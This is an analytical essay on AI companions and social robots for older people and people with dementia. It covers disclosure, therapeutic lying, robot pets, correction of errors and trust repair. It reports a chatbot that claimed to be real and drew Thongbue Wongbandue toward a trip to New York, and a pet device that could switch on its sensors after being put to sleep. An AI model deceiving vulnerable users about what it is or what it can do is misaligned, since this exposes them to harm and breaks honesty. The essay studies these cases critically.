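Users can't tell these boundaries from a device's appearance. The technicians behind the cartoon pet can notice a fall if it happens within view of the tablet. ElliQ, the tabletop companion robot, also has a camera and a microphone. But *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a consumer device that can't move around the home and is not intended to detect medical conditions. It still asks about the user's wellbeing and gives health reminders, so an owner might well expect it to notice an emergency.

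Hyodol is a soft talking doll used in South Korea. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* describes it as a 20-inch doll designed to simulate a grandchild. According to *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, it asks about mood, pain, meals and sleep, and shares all its monitoring data with the user's guardians and local welfare centres. This can bring help quickly, but a user who confides in the doll as if it were a grandchild may not expect a welfare centre to receive a report.

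Hyodol also prompts users to hold its hand after taking their medicine. Neither this gesture nor the pill box sensor shows whether they swallowed it.

### Companions already in use

Ageing departments in 21 US states have distributed more than 20,000 furry robot pets to lonely older people, according to a report cited by Berridge and colleagues. Audacy's *'Epidemic of loneliness'* reports that Intuition Robotics and New York's Office for the Aging had made 834 of the company's ElliQ companion robots available by 14 November, apparently in 2023.

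The evaluations of talking companions are much smaller, and the most favourable figures come from organisations with an interest in the result.

| Device | People studied | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ, US and Canadian programmes | 173 of 278 users approached | 80% felt less lonely with the robot | Company data, in a paper co-written by company staff |
| ElliQ, New York State | 107 users | "95% reduction in loneliness" | State agency running the programme |
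| Hyodol, South Korea | 12 frequent users, four of them older adults | The older adults saw it as a family-like figure | University researchers |

Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that the people who answered the ElliQ survey had used the robot on more days than those who didn't answer. The robot also presented the survey, which may have made some users reluctant to say that it wasn't helping. The New York figure, which Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) repeats, could mean either that 95% of users felt less lonely or that loneliness fell by 95%, which would be far more surprising. Some of the 107 users also belonged to the group of 173, so the two results are not independent.

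Hyodol's effect on mood is uncertain. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* cites a study in which depressive symptoms fell significantly. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes another in which changes in loneliness and depression were not statistically significant.

*Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) analysed eight months of conversations with a version of the Hyodol doll that used a ChatGPT model. To be included, the 12 users had to talk to the doll at least once a day on average, and case managers had to judge them capable of conversation. The sample therefore consists of committed users and probably excludes people with more severe impairment. Users who saw the doll as family did not necessarily think it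 was alive or misunderstand what it could do.

Broadbent and colleagues say that explaining what ElliQ was and what it could do for people was a challenge. Their survey covered loneliness, health, cognition, mood and quality of life, but not whether users understood the explanation, so an owner could rate the robot highly on every question and still believe that it would call an ambulance. Broadbent and colleagues also don't report what the programmes told users about emergencies.

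*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code of ethics of the company that makes ElliQ. Under the code, the robot must never pose as human and must be open about its abilities and limits. It should also remind users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp and has no face, which supports the message. Two of the paper's authors work for the company. The analysis covers documents, so it can't show how reliably the robot recognises a confused user.

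### Do people want a human-like companion?

A study in Singapore gives some reason to doubt that an obviously artificial companion will put users off, though companies may worry that it will. According to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026), researchers asked 140 adults aged 60 to 89 to try Ami Chat, a talking chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a Singaporean woman. Participants were less inclined to use it in daily life if they found it more human-like, and more inclined if they found it authentic or felt that talking to it was like talking to a friend.

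This correlation is based on differences in how people perceived one chatbot, so it doesn't show that making a chatbot look less human would increase its use. The researchers measured intentions rather than actual use. The participants lived in the community, so the result may not apply to people with dementia or in care homes. People who rated their health less positively were more interested in a companion, and this was partly linked to difficulty concentrating. If that holds more widely, the people most interested in a companion may find its disclosures harder to follow.

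Berridge and colleagues asked 825 US adults, with an average age of 64, how they would feel if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe that an artificial companion was human. About 69% said they would be somewhat or very uncomfortable, rising to 73% of those aged 65 and over, while nearly a third of the sample would be comfortable. Roughly a quarter reported memory problems, and their answers did not clearly differ from everyone else's. The sample was mostly white and well educated, and people may feel differently once they have dementia. Whether carers should leave a comforting belief alone is a separate dispute.

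### When to disclose

A device can disclose what it is at set-up, on a timer, when the user asks, or when a false belief is about to lead to action. None of the studies described here compares these options, but each option's weaknesses are fairly clear.

Set-up is the best time to inform carers, and a person with mild dementia may still be able to decide how much monitoring she accepts. However, she may forget what she heard, and introducing JustoCat as a robot didn't permanently settle the question of what it was. Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, reviewed 25 publications on health-coaching robots and similar technologies and recommend seeking consent regularly and repeating the information about the technology.

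New York law requires companion chatbots to give a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. If a user remembers each notice for 10 minutes, a notice every three hours would stay in her mind for 10 of every 180 minutes, or about 6% of the time. A notice every 15 minutes would raise that to about 67%, but it would interrupt her 12 times in three hours and she might stop listening. Bue already had a notice at the start, and a three-hour timer might never have gone off because his entire transcript ran to only about a thousand words.

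Answering truthfully when asked avoids needless interruptions, and it would have mattered most in Bue's case. The rule has to cover indirect questions too. When he asked where Billie lived, a useful answer would have been "I'm a computer program. I don't have a home, and nobody is waiting for you in New York." He would then not have had to work out what "AI" meant for his plan. The chatbot should also stop the romantic talk after such an answer, because another flirtatious message would undermine it.

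Some users, such as a woman spooning food into a robot cat, never ask what the system is or what it can do, because they have no doubt. For them, the disclosure has to come when they are about to act on a mistaken belief. A chatbot can look for signs such as a request for an address, a plan to travel, an offer of money or a remark like "You'll ring them if I fall." A robot cat may not be able to detect the food, so a carer has to notice.

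Possible harm is a better reason for a device to state its limits than a user's affection alone. The man who loved PARO also knew about its batteries, and correcting every tender remark would pester people who already understand what the device is. A designer could list the situations in which a mistaken belief is dangerous, including travel, money, medicine, emergencies and private information, and have the device state the relevant limit whenever one arises.

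If a woman has fallen in the hall and calls out to a device that can't summon help, she learns too late that it can't call an ambulance. Someone has to discover that limit during set-up and give her an alarm button she can use from the floor.

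## When the truth distresses a person with dementia

Learning that a device can't call an ambulance is unlikely to upset anyone for long, but other truths are much harder to hear. A widow with dementia may ask the device where her husband is, and if it answers that he has died, she may grieve as though she were hearing it for the first time. Carers can correct a mistaken belief like hers, go along with it or respond to the feeling behind it. Designers of talking companions for people with dementia have to choose among the same responses.

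### Correcting, validating and lying

In reality orientation, carers remind a person of facts such as the date, where she is and who has died. In validation, which the American social worker Naomi Feil developed, they respond to the emotion without correcting the factual mistake. If a woman of 90 asks anxiously for her mother, a carer might ask what she would like to tell her mother. Therapeutic lying means telling a person something false for her own good, usually to calm her.

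*What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2016) describes five responses in order of increasing deception, though they overlap in practice. It reports on an inquiry by the UK's Mental Health Foundation, whose panel of 21 included two people with dementia and two carers. Its running example is Nora, a care home resident who asks where her husband John is, although he has died.

| Response | What the carer does | What Nora may then believe |
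|---|---|---|
| Telling the whole truth | Takes her somewhere quiet, looks at photographs with her and talks about John's funeral | John has died |
| Looking for another meaning | Asks how she and John met | Nothing new about where he is |
| Distracting | Says she isn't sure and offers to show her the new tulips | The carer doesn't know |
| Going along with | Agrees that John could still be at work, since it's only 2.30 | John is at work |
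| Lying | Tells her that John is at work, to stop her accusing another resident of hiding him | John is at work |

The panel distinguished going along with a belief from lying because a carer who goes along joins a belief the person already holds. Designers could turn this into a rule that a companion may let a mistaken belief pass but must never add details to it. If a man says a friend is coming to tea, the companion could ask about the friend but not say he'll arrive at three. The distinction matters less for Nora, because the last two responses leave her with the same belief. If she goes out at six to meet John, it won't matter whether she or the companion first mentioned his job.

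### How often carers lie, and what people with dementia want

Lying is common in dementia care. Hughes (2021), in *Truthfulness and the person living with dementia*, cites a survey in which 96% of nurses and care staff in UK settings had lied to people with dementia. In another, 69% of psychiatrists in north-east England had lied while looking after someone who lacked capacity, when they thought it was in that person's best interests. Only 38% of those approached replied. *Therapeutic lying* reports that most of the Brazilian speech and language therapists it surveyed had also lied. These surveys show how many professionals have ever lied, not how often.

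For *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024), the lead researcher worked as a nurse on two hospital wards in north-east England for people with moderate to severe dementia. In 338 hours she recorded 250 untruths by 63 staff as they happened, or about one every 80 minutes. She counted anything short of the whole truth, so the total includes a nurse saying "See you later alligator" as well as a nurse passing off paracetamol as "a little drink". Blatant lies were the largest category, and staff had planned none of them.

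The effect of a lie depended mostly on how and why staff told it. When a patient called for his mother, a healthcare assistant said reassuringly that she was at home, and he stopped asking. When a nurse brusquely told a patient that her daughter wanted her to take her painkillers, the patient spat them out. Murray and colleagues conclude that lies tend to work if the teller is genuine and wants to meet the patient's needs rather than finish a task. Nobody knows whether this would apply to a machine, whose warm tone isn't evidence that it cares. The researchers judged each lie by the patient's immediate reaction, so they could have missed a gradual loss of trust.

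People with memory problems accept some lies. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (Casey, Lynch and colleagues, 2020) reports on focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. All of them rejected deliberate lying with the intention to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" to ease distress if the carer knew the person. A daughter meets that condition more easily than a device does. In the survey by Berridge and colleagues, most American adults said they would be uncomfortable if a carer let them believe an artificial companion was human. Someone may therefore accept a comforting lie from her daughter, but not one from a machine or one about what the machine is.

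Carers may also overestimate the pain that the truth will cause. People who defend lying usually cite the widow who is devastated each time she hears of her husband's death. Hughes, who spent 25 years working in dementia care, remembers distressing cases but none in which carers had to keep lying long term. In one case, sons insisted that staff hide their mother's death from their father. He became so violent that he needed psychotropic medication. A member of staff told him anyway. He was very upset, but his agitation eased and he came off the drugs. Another resident grieved all over again whenever she heard that her husband and son had died. Carers kept telling her the truth, which became easier over time, and she eventually recalled both deaths on her own.

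These are one doctor's recollections, and Hughes also remembers a lie that spared a man an injection of a psychotropic drug. But the recollections show that agitation can come from not knowing. Hiding a death also commits other people to the lie. In *Care That Matters*, nursing home staff said they felt forced to keep lying when families had hidden the truth from a resident.

### What the guidance recommends

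The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2009), in *Dementia*, and the Mental Health Foundation's panel reached similar conclusions, which Hughes summarises as telling the truth if at all possible and deceiving only if necessary to avoid distress. The panel accepted outright lies only in extreme circumstances, to prevent physical or psychological harm. If a person has the capacity to make a decision, such as whether to shower, carers should use only the truth to try to change her mind.

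The panel's test is whether the truth causes "unnecessary distress", which is difficult for carers to judge. It accepted that grief can be necessary, and that protecting someone from all sadness denies them part of adult life. It advised carers to try again later if telling the truth went badly, because the person's memory or perception may have changed.

Newer guidance gives more weight to the person's own reality. Alzheimers NZ's *When someone asks for mum* suggests carers ask whose reality they are working with, and says that stepping into the person's reality for a while can be the kindest response. Murray and colleagues still regard truth as the starting point but call lying a useful intervention. Some philosophers go further and argue that making truth the default can exclude people whose sense of reality differs.

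There is a good argument for holding technology to a stricter standard than carers. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, ranks ways of overcoming a person's refusal, from explaining better to using force. Deception comes just before coercion, because the person doesn't know about it and hasn't consented. Nordgren thinks strong pressure can be justified for food or essential medicine, but that carers should be more reluctant to use it for assistive devices, which are usually optional. By this reasoning, a carer may be justified in hiding an essential pill in food, but not in telling a woman that a robot is a real cat so that she'll accept it.

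A voice companion can often respond to the feeling without saying anything false. If Nora asks where John is, it could say, "You're thinking about John. How did you two meet?" It could truthfully say "I don't know where he is" only if it had no record of his death. If she asks directly whether he is dead, the companion should not deny it. It could say, "Your daughter can talk to you about John. I'm ringing her now." This is evasive but true, and it brings in someone who can stay with her while she grieves.

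The device shouldn't assume that Nora is confused. The John she is asking about might be a neighbour, and the panel warned carers not to dismiss an unusual belief just because the person has dementia. If the device invents comforting facts, it also gives her family a reason to doubt its other answers, including those about her pills.

### How residents respond to robot animals

A robot animal's fur, purring and movement can mislead people, as can words. For *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (2024), Persson, Thunman and colleagues spent about 100 hours in five Swedish dementia homes that used inexpensive robot cats and dogs. They recorded conversations with 44 care workers and 15 residents and filmed some of the encounters. Residents could be happy or upset with the robots whether or not they thought the animals were real.

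| | Seems to take the robot for an animal | Seems to take the robot for an object |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys it | Viviane invites the cat to sleep with her | Harry notices that the cat only looks straight ahead, but finds it "great" |
| Is upset by it | A woman fears that the meowing cat is hungry or in pain | Dora asks, "But why are you tricking me?" |

A care worker told Dora at the start that the cat was a robot, but this didn't protect her once the care worker began playing along. After stroking the cat for a while, Dora noticed that its ears felt odd and suggested taking it to a vet. The care worker agreed that this might be a good idea. Dora then looked more closely, realised that the cat wasn't real and was offended.

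Swedish ethical guidelines say that patients should be informed of a robot's actual status and abilities. Persson and colleagues consider this kind of transparency rule somewhat naive. Much of the time, staff and residents are making small talk or playing, and the same resident may treat a robot as an animal one minute and a curiosity the next. When a resident, Elisabeth, first saw a robot cat, she asked, "Is it alive?" A care worker put it on the table without answering. Elisabeth then asked whether it peed indoors, and the care worker reassured her that "he" didn't. Soon she was stroking the cat and talking to it.

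This shows why a technical explanation could miss the point of a resident's question, but not that the truth would have spoiled her pleasure. "No, it's a toy cat, so it won't make a mess" would have addressed the same worry, and Harry enjoyed a robot he seemed to recognise as artificial. The researchers didn't compare open introductions with vague ones. Elisabeth also had a care worker beside her, so the findings are a poor guide to a robot someone uses alone.

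Care professionals disagree about how much it matters if a robot pet deceives people with dementia. Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023), in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, analysed interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes, only seven of whom had used a robot pet with residents. Most cared more about residents' wellbeing than about deception, and those who had used the robots did not worry about residents taking them for real animals. But one care professional feared that a resident who thought the pet was real could become distressed on noticing that it never ate or drank, and wanted staff to introduce it as a robot.

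Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019) interviewed 20 health professionals and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*. One doctor felt that using robots meant deceiving people and saw this as a matter of dignity. Another interviewee saw no ethical problem and compared a robot cat to a child's toy car. A child normally knows that the car is a toy, so the comparison doesn't cover a person with dementia who believes the cat is real. Neither interview study included people with dementia.

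### Can a robot deceive without lying?

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines?*, object to the delusion itself, because people want to be loved and cared for, not just to feel that they are. A robot can't love anyone, so a woman who feels loved by one is missing what she values, even if she never finds out. This argument doesn't apply to people who enjoy a robot without being deluded about what it is, like the man who loved PARO and pointed out its batteries. For someone with severe dementia who does believe a robot loves them, the Nuffield Council's account of wellbeing is helpful because it includes moment-to-moment pleasure as well as more objective factors such as mental ability. Such a false belief can be a real loss, but repeatedly correcting it can do more harm.

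Elisabeth could have been deceived even though nobody told her that the cat was alive. Amanda and Noel Sharkey included deception among the risks of robot care for older people in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), they argue that deception occurs when a robot's appearance and behaviour create a false belief, even if nobody intended it, and that it is wrong when it leads to harm. Wangmo and colleagues similarly call a robot's lifelike shape "implicit deception".

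The Sharkeys' approach is useful even if it stretches the word "deception" too far, because it lets us consider who can prevent the harm without first proving that someone meant to mislead. For example, Kirtley and Williamson mention that people with dementia can mistake a shiny floor for water. The floor isn't deceiving them, but a care home should still replace it.

Hughes, by contrast, focuses on intention. A lie involves an intention to deceive, but the same words can serve a different purpose in other circumstances. In an emergency, a carer who tells Nora that John is at work may be comforting her, which Hughes calls "conforming to the reality". He considers this regrettable but excusable in extreme cases. A designer can't easily use the same defence, because the carer is responding to Nora's distress at that moment, while a scripted falsehood would reach every user who asked a similar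 question.

Andreas Matthias (2015), in *Robot Lies in Health Care*, argues that a robot may deceive a patient under certain conditions concerning her interests, her autonomy and the preservation of trust. This is more realistic than a complete ban, but somebody has to decide whether the conditions hold. The nurse with the painkillers may well have thought that her lie served the patient, although Murray and colleagues judged that she mainly wanted to finish her medication round. A company that profits from longer conversations with its companion has a similar conflict of interest.

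In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher (2020) distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot can mislead someone about the outside world, for example by saying that John is at work. It can suggest that it has a feeling or ability it lacks, as when a companion says, "I missed you." Or it can hide an ability it has, like the cartoon pet that could switch on its sensors after its user had put it to sleep. Danaher considers the third kind a form of betrayal and the most serious of the three, and he is much more tolerant of the second.

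That ranking makes sense for users who can look after their own interests, since they can't guard against a microphone they don't know about. It works less well for cognitively vulnerable users, because a designer can't tell how dangerous a deception is from its type. A purring robot cat and the chatbot that told Thongbue Wongbandue it was real both belong to the second kind, but the chatbot also gave him a reason to travel to New York.

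### Comforting beliefs and dangerous ones

A better test, as with the timing of disclosures, is what the person is likely to do because of the belief. A woman who thinks a robot seal is alive may stroke it, talk to it and sleep better, so nobody needs to correct her. But if she thinks the device in her kitchen is her doctor, she may tell it about a pain in her chest and then wait for treatment. The device has to correct her, even if this frightens her, by saying "I'm not a doctor. I'm ringing for help now."

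The test gives clear answers in these two cases, but a belief that starts out harmless can become harmful. A participant in the study by Koh and colleagues described a resident who kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot pet. She couldn't walk to the kitchen safely by herself, so her belief that the pet was alive put her at risk of a fall, and she became irritated when staff stopped her. Another resident grew so possessive of a robot that she wouldn't let anyone else hold it. Someone who had approved the belief on the first day would probably not have foreseen either problem.

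This is a serious objection to any fixed list of harmless beliefs, though less so where someone can see what a belief leads to and step in. Nursing home staff may notice the first trip to the kitchen, but a woman who lives alone could make that trip every night until she falls. The same robot and belief may therefore be acceptable in a supervised lounge but too risky in her flat, at least until someone has found out how she behaves with the robot.

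It may also be easier to change the robot than to change what the person believes about it. In one of the Swedish homes, the woman who worried about the meowing cat was calm once staff had turned off its sound, and she could still feel it purring. A manufacturer could turn the sound off by default, or leave out sounds that suggest hunger or pain. This wouldn't settle whether the robot is deceptive, but it would remove a reason for her to worry about it or get up to feed it.

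### Recording a person's wishes early

People could also say in advance how truthful they want others to be. Kirtley and Williamson recommend that care plans record a person's views on truth-telling. Most of the people Wangmo and colleagues interviewed favoured advance directives about assistive technology, which people would write while they could still make their own decisions.

"Do you want us to be honest?" is too vague, since nearly everyone would say yes. More useful questions would describe a situation:

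- If you ask for someone who has died, do you want us to tell you each time?
- If you came to believe that a robot cat was real, would you want us to correct you?
- May a device pretend to be a person if that comforts you?

The answers would guide carers but couldn't settle every case. The Mental Health Foundation's panel heard many examples of people whose opinions changed substantially in later life. A woman who once wrote "Always tell me the truth" may now be inconsolable whenever she hears about John. Another who found robot pets insulting may now refuse to put one down. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that neither past nor present wishes automatically take precedence. Carers should consider how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress it causes. The Council also recommends starting care planning early and reviewing it regularly.

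A device should correct a dangerous belief even if the person has a recorded preference for comfort. For example, if a woman once agreed to be told a few kind untruths about her husband, that agreement doesn't cover letting her believe a chatbot is her doctor.

Wangmo and colleagues' interviewees thought that signs of distress should be able to override an earlier agreement, as in process consent. One asked what would happen if a patient disliked a robot and the robot didn't detect this. A person would then have to notice the patient's dislike and be able to take the robot away.

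## Admitting errors and correcting them

Even a truthful device will sometimes be wrong. If it mishears the user, she may notice at once, and the device should repair the misunderstanding quickly in the conversation. It may also detect hours later that it gave her a wrong answer. The correction should then still help if she forgets part of it, and if she has already acted on the answer, somebody also has to deal with the consequences.

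### Who repairs a failed conversation

*It feels like hard work trying to talk to it* (Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues, 2025) studied a voice assistant that asked people at set times whether they had taken their medicine. It ran for 20 weeks in the homes of seven people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and their carers. In 324 of 844 exchanges (38%), the assistant's reply didn't fit what the user expected. One man with MCI asked, "Did I take my heart pill today?" The assistant said it wasn't sure and told him to try again.

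Rewording the question would not have helped the man, because the assistant couldn't look up what he had reported earlier. This lack of memory played a part in 68% of the breakdowns, compared with 39% for problems of wording and tone (some breakdowns involved both). An assistant that tells a user to rephrase a question it can't answer in any form wastes her effort and suggests that she asked it badly. When people told the assistant they didn't remember the answer to its question, it suggested checking the pill box, which would have been a good reply to the man's question too.

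*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2024) reports on four weeks of recorded Alexa use in the homes of 15 older adults, who were not recruited for cognitive impairment. About a quarter of the 2,552 exchanges failed. Users tried to fix 65% of the errors, usually by repeating themselves. Alexa tried to fix fewer than 5%, though its attempts succeeded more often. Counting each failed request and its retries as one error, users eventually resolved 46%. They got no better at this over the four weeks, so practice alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

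One woman in that study answered a ringing reminder with "Alexa, I took my medicine." Alexa didn't understand, and the alarm stopped only when she said "Cancel the alert." The device didn't record that she had taken the medicine, which someone with memory loss might ask about an hour later. In the MCI study, users couldn't change a medication report once they had given it, even if they had said "yes" by mistake.

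Carers often stepped in when the assistant failed, and one called it "another thing I have to manage." Mahmood and colleagues judged that users noticed about 80% of breakdowns, but people with memory loss may notice fewer, especially when the wrong reply sounds plausible.

Neither study counted how often people blamed themselves. Mathur and colleagues found that participants were often reluctant to put all the blame on the system. One participant, a carer, said, "we just need to know the right words and timings", but we can't infer from her comment how people with MCI saw their own part in the failures. A designer can at least avoid encouraging self-blame by having the device say "I didn't catch that" instead of "Try saying it differently."

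Breakdowns may also become more upsetting as people get used to a device. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a case study of a person with Down syndrome, describes frustration in the later stages, when the participant had started to treat Alexa as a conversational partner. Alexa often lost track of what they had just been talking about.

### Asking for the missing words

People with dementia pause often and at length, so voice assistants tend to interrupt them. *You have interrupted me again!* (Addlesee and Eshghi, 2024) compared ways to recover from these interruptions, using written questions cut short.

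| What the system had to work with | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The full question | 46.4% |
| The cut-off question, plus the missing words after a clarification request | 45.6% |
| The cut-off question, plus a model's guess at the rest | 11% to 15% |

When a question was interrupted, asking for the missing words recovered almost everything that had been lost, while guessing them did badly. Given "Who wrote", one model completed the question with *The Great Gatsby*, when the original asked about Harry Potter. A wrong guess about a medicine could be dangerous, because the device would confidently answer a question the user hadn't asked.

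The test assumed that the user would supply the right missing words, and no one with dementia took part. A real user might have forgotten what she was going to say. Short prompts may help. If she says "Did I take my..." and stops, "Your what?" lets her carry on from there, whereas "Please repeat your question" makes her start again. Without examples to follow, GPT-4 responded to 91% of the cut-off questions with a full sentence, but it mostly switched to short prompts when given a few examples.

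The device should also wait longer before it speaks. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that interviewed 30 adults with suspected dementia. It allowed five seconds of silence, or ten after questions that needed a longer answer, and rephrased questions that people hadn't understood. Participants liked its patience. The researchers chose these times by watching interviews, so others might work better.

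Some misunderstandings become clear only when the user says something that contradicts an earlier answer. Yadav and colleagues designed their assistant to point out the conflict instead of silently overwriting the first answer. The assistant also confirms in plain words what it has done, which gives the user another chance to notice a mistake.

### Why people may remember the false version

When an AI system tells a user that something it said earlier was false, she may later remember the claim but forget that it was false. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, showed 32 younger and 32 older adults a series of health claims, such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each labelled true or false. The older adults were 71 to 86 years old and had no serious medical disorders. Participants saw some claims once and others three times, always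 with the label. Half an hour or three days later, they had to say which claims were true. The table shows how often they remembered a "false" claim as true.

| Group and delay | Labelled false once | Labelled false three times |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, 3 days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, 3 days | 24% | 14% |

Repeating the warning that a claim was false helped older adults for half an hour but backfired after three days. Skurnik and colleagues argue that each repetition makes the claim more familiar, and that this familiarity outlasts the memory of the warning. People then tend to assume the claim is true because it is familiar.

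In a second experiment, older adults saw some claims twice with no label before learning that they were false. After 20 minutes, they remembered 35% of these as true, compared with 24% of the claims they had seen once with an immediate label. The delayed correction is closer to what happens with a device, where the user may hear a wrong answer several times before anyone corrects it.

Later research gives reasons not to overstate the danger. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* applies a stricter test, counting a correction as backfiring only if people believe the claim more after it than before, or more than people who never heard the claim. It found little evidence of this. Skurnik and colleagues compared one warning with three, so their results don't show that a correction is worse than saying nothing. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to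 reproduce an earlier backfire effect with vaccine myths.

A reminder of the false claim might even help, because people who see it again could connect it with the correction and remember the two together. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* tested this in younger and older adults. But it requires remembering the correction, and someone with Alzheimer's disease often won't.

These experiments did not study dementia, but there is reason to think the risk is higher in people who have it. The review *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that people with the disease have false memories more often than healthy people and may act on them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes the tendency to believe repeated statements as robust in both clinical groups and the general population.

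### How to word a correction

The device should still correct a dangerous mistake, but it can do so without repeating the false claim. If it says, "It's not true that you took your pill this morning," the woman may remember only "you took your pill this morning." If it says, "Your pill is still in the box," any part she remembers is either true or harmless. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) similarly recommend making the true information as easy to take in as possible, because many corrections accidentally make the false information easy to take in instead.

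The device should first say what is true, in words that won't mislead the user if they remember only part of them. It can then admit the mistake without restating it, by saying "I got this wrong earlier." If the user asks what it said before, it should tell them. Nobody has tested this wording on people with dementia, but it takes no extra effort, and the case for it doesn't depend on how often corrections backfire.

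Some mistakes aren't worth raising. If the device gave the wrong year for a film and the woman has probably forgotten the conversation, an unprompted correction could confuse her for no benefit. The device can give the right year if she asks again. A wrong answer about her pill is worth correcting unprompted, because she could still act on it.

The device should also be able to change its answer and the record when it gets new evidence, such as a carer's report, but not just because the user keeps insisting. Giving up a right answer for that reason could be as harmful as making an original error.

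### When the user has already acted

Correcting the belief is not enough if the user has already skipped a dose or taken a second one. Hospitals face a similar problem when a medical error harms a patient. Patients generally want staff to apologize and to tell them, without being asked, what happened, what it means for their health and what staff will do about it.

Some hospitals have built programmes around these wishes. The best known is at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which began to disclose errors and offer compensation in the early 2000s. Malpractice claims and lawsuits fell afterwards. However, claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. Fewer lawsuits also don't show that patients understood what staff told them, and understanding is the main difficulty for someone with dementia.

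A device can cover the same three points, but in a different order. A patient in hospital can hear the whole story before deciding what to do next, but a woman with dementia may forget the start by the time the device reaches the instruction, so the instruction should come early. The full account of what went wrong is more useful to her carer and the pharmacist, who can remember it and use it.

The urgency depends on which mistake the device made. If it wrongly told her she had taken her pill, there may still be time to take the missed dose. But she may have taken a second pill if it wrongly told her she hadn't taken the first. A correction can't undo that, so the device should get urgent advice for her before it explains anything.

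### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Researchers have tested what a robot should say after a mistake, mostly by measuring how much people trust it afterwards. Their experiments cover tasks such as delivery and navigation, not dementia care. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three failures, no apology, explanation, denial or promise had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials worked worst, and the other three were about equally effective. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that in an experiment of this kind, the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover.

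Explanations seem to work better when they are specific. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites research in which detailed explanations restored more trust than a general acknowledgement, and other research in which adding an apology helped further. For the kitchen device, a specific explanation would be "I only know when the box opens." Unlike an apology alone, this also tells the user about one of the device's actual limits.

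Promises to improve are riskier. In another experiment that *Oops, I Did It Again* describes, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that said nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also warns that broken promises can make matters worse. Yet designers tend to include them. The robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) said "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again", and even one of its longer explanations ended with a similar assurance.

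The kitchen device couldn't keep such a promise. Its illustrative error rate is one wrong "yes" in nine. If the woman asks once a day after the box has opened and the errors are independent, the chance of no further mistake is about 44% over a week (8/9)⁷ and about 3% over a month (8/9)³⁰.

Restoring her trust would be the wrong goal for a device this unreliable. If an apology makes her trust all its answers more, she will follow more of the wrong ones as well as the right ones. Ideally, she would trust it about when the box opened but not about whether she swallowed the pill. The designer can protect her better by stopping the device from answering "yes" based on the lid sensor.

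Apologies can also mislead. The man with MCI who asked about his heart pill liked the assistant's apologies, which sounded to him "like she genuinely feels sorry". A brief "I'm sorry, I got that wrong" is polite, but an assistant shouldn't act out remorse to win back his confidence.

Memory loss makes trust an even poorer measure of success. The woman may forget the mistake by the next morning and trust the device as much as before, whatever it said. Her daughter will remember it, so she needs an accurate record of the device's errors to decide whether her mother should keep using it.

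### The heart pill at two o'clock

At noon, the woman asks whether she has taken her heart pill. The device wrongly says yes, because its sensor recorded the box opening at 8:05. At two, a neighbour mentions to the woman's daughter having opened the box that morning to refill it and closed it again. The daughter adds this to the device's record. The sensor has recorded no other opening, so today's pill should still be in the box.

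The device should correct itself without waiting for her to ask again: "Today's heart pill is still in your pill box. Please leave it there for now. I'm ringing your pharmacist. I'm sorry, I got this wrong earlier." She hears the correct information first, then what to do and who is helping, and the admission comes last because she can safely forget it.

"Leave it there for now" is only a temporary instruction, and the device can replace it with the pharmacist's advice on late doses if it has any stored. If the evidence is weaker, such as a loose pill on the table that could be yesterday's, the device should go back to saying that it can't tell whether she took today's pill.

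Whenever the device detects that it gave her a wrong answer about taking a medicine, it should alert both the pharmacist and a carer, if she has agreed to this in advance. It should do so even if she replies "All right, dear", because she may forget the correction within a few minutes. It should not wait to check whether she remembers the noon answer, because even if she has forgotten the conversation, she might still have a vague feeling that she has dealt with the pill.

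| Who | What the device should tell them |
|---|---|
| The woman | Where the pill is, what to do now and who is helping |
| The pharmacist | The medicine and dose, when she should have taken it, what the device told her at noon, and that she has dementia |
| Her daughter | What went wrong, what the pharmacist advised and what somebody still needs to check |

The alert should stay open until a person confirms that she has followed the pharmacist's advice. Opening the box again would not be enough, since that is how the mistake began. If the pharmacist doesn't answer within the time set for that medicine, the device should ring the backup number. If she feels faint, has chest pain or may have taken two pills, it should call for urgent help first.

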